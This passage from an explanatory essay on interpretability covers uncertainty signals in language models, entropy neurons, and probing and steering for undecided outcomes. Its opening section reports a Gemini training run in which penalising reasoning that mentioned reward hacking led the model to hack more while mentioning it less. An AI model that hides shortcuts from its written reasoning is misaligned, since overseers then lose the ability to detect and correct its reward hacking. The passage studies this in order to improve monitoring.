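Google has described a similar problem with written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (forms of reward hacking) to the model's chain of thought. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the model's safety card. The run was small and not part of any production model.

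During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

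The comparison with entropy is only an analogy. A model can stop writing about a shortcut and still take it just as often, but it can't lower its entropy at a position without changing how often it writes each token there. That makes entropy harder to fake, but training can still weaken either sign without reducing the behavior reviewers are looking for. To check for this, developers could label errors in responses from before and after training and compare how many fall at uncertain positions.

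### Neurons that set a model's confidence

Part of a model's entropy comes from components that have little to do with which token it prefers. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how a small group of "entropy neurons" (individual units in the model's hidden layers) changes a model's confidence while mostly leaving its top choice alone.

As a model processes a token, each layer adds to a list of numbers called the residual stream. After the last layer, a step called layer normalisation divides the list by its standard deviation. A matrix then converts the result into the token scores that go into softmax.

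In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the residual stream is a list of 768 numbers, which the unembedding matrix converts into a score for each possible next token. About a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no direct effect on the scores, and entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. Their output increases the standard deviation of the list, so layer normalisation divides the whole list by a larger number. This shrinks the differences between the scores and moves the probabilities closer together.

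For example, suppose two tokens have scores that differ by 2. The more likely one has a probability of 0.88, and the entropy is 0.53 bits. If the entropy neurons double the standard deviation, the difference falls to 1, the probability falls to 0.73, and the entropy rises to 0.84 bits. The same token is still more likely. This has the same effect as raising the temperature to 2, except that the model does it internally and can vary the amount by position.

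To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons in GPT-2 Small at their average activity and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, then repeated the measurement with the normalisation held constant. Holding it constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect of the six entropy neurons, which shows that this part of the effect came through the normalisation step. They also found entropy neurons in several other families of models, up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. All the models tested are small and old compared with those of 2026.

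They also found neurons that raise or lower each token's score according to how common the token is. When a model is very uncertain, its probabilities tend to move towards each token's overall frequency in its training text. High entropy may then mean that the model is falling back on common tokens rather than choosing between specific alternatives.

Entropy neurons are active when a model continues a passage that repeats earlier text. They lower its confidence that the repetition will go on, which limits the training penalty if the prediction is wrong. Flagging uncertain tokens could therefore pick out positions where the model is uncertain only about whether the text will keep repeating.

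Changes in entropy still affect the text, since the model will write other tokens more often if the top token's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. But two positions with the same preferred token can fall on opposite sides of an uncertainty threshold because the entropy neurons were more active at one of them. An interpretability researcher who compares uncertain positions with confident ones may therefore find neurons that adjust confidence and mistake them for neurons that determine which token the model prefers.

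One response is to measure uncertainty before softmax. *Semantic Energy* (2025) uses the model's raw scores to detect hallucinations, because they contain information that softmax removes. For example, adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Entropy neurons would still influence the measurement, though, because layer normalisation rescales the raw scores too.

### Internal signs of an open outcome

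For many purposes, researchers would rather know whether the outcome is still open than whether the next token is uncertain. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and estimated the outcome distribution at each position with Forking Paths Analysis.

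Their first experiment used steering, which means changing a model's activations to push it towards a particular answer. For each target answer, they collected 500 responses that ended in that answer and 500 that ended in another. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations. They added this vector to the activations from a chosen token onwards, sampled ten continuations, and measured how much more often the model gave the target answer than without steering.

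In one problem, a seller makes a 10% profit by selling a book for 27.50, and the model must find the profit or loss at 25.75. The book cost 25, so the correct answer is a 3% profit. At the 114th token, the model wrote that it would calculate the "loss", and a 3% loss became by far the most likely answer. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well before that token but almost never after it.

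Steering success correlated with the unsteered probability of the target answer, at 0.57 in this problem and 0.64 on average over four problems (both on logarithmic scales). Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model is unsure of its final answer. The evidence is thin because neighbouring positions are not independent and a single sharp drop in both measures can produce much of the correlation. The study also included only problems on which the model gave its most common answer in 40% to 60% of trial runs.

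This comparison did not include token entropy. The outcome could still be undecided at positions where the next token is nearly certain, such as a comma halfway through an argument. Steering might work there, and a researcher who tried it only at high-entropy tokens would miss those positions.

Despite this result, researchers may still be able to steer confident habits. Zur and colleagues cite Arditi and others, who found a vector that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request, and the first words of a refusal are often nearly certain. The difference may be that in the book problem the model had already written "loss", and everything after it had to follow from that word. To change the opening at position C, a researcher would probably have to intervene before the summary began.

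The second experiment tested whether activations can replace resampling. Using ten mathematics problems, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the outcome distribution from the activations at a single token. The KL divergence between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

They then trained another probe on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, as it read the same text. This probe's error was 0.19. Much of the information was therefore in the text, where any capable model could find it. Llama's own activations predicted its outcomes even better, which suggests that they contain information about its next steps that isn't in the text. Part of the gap could have another cause, such as Gemma's smaller size.

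The researchers tested both probes on positions held out from training, but apparently not on new problems, which gave the probes an advantage. The outcome distribution is usually almost the same from one token to the next, so a probe could do well by matching a position to a nearby one from training. A reviewer would need a probe that worked on unfamiliar texts. Developers would still have to resample many texts to train it, but running it afterwards would add very little computation. It could show whether an outcome was open or settled, which entropy can't do, but someone would still have to judge whether the outcome was good.

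### Where to look for different kinds of choice

Uncertain positions are useful for studying a choice between continuations that are both still likely. At position B, researchers could force "protect" in one copy of the summary and "restrict" in another, then track how the activations and the conclusion diverge. Resampling would show whether the difference lasts. If the two copies soon converged, there would be little reason to study that position further.

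When a model settles a choice early, researchers need to look at positions before the one where the choice appears in the text. In the rhyme about the carrot, the activations at the line break revealed more than the uncertainty at "rabbit" could have. Similarly, if a model already has an answer when it starts to reason, probing the first few sentences may be more informative than probing every later "wait".

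To study a model's habits, researchers usually need to examine tokens that the model predicts with confidence. For example, to find out why a model almost always opens with the tenants' side, they could compare it with its base version at the first token, or change details of the prompt until the preference weakens. They could then look for activations that differ between the original and changed prompts.

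Some choices have no position in the text, such as when a model given a misleading hint leaves out a "Wait" it would otherwise have written. To study these omissions, researchers have to compare many responses to the same question with and without the hint.
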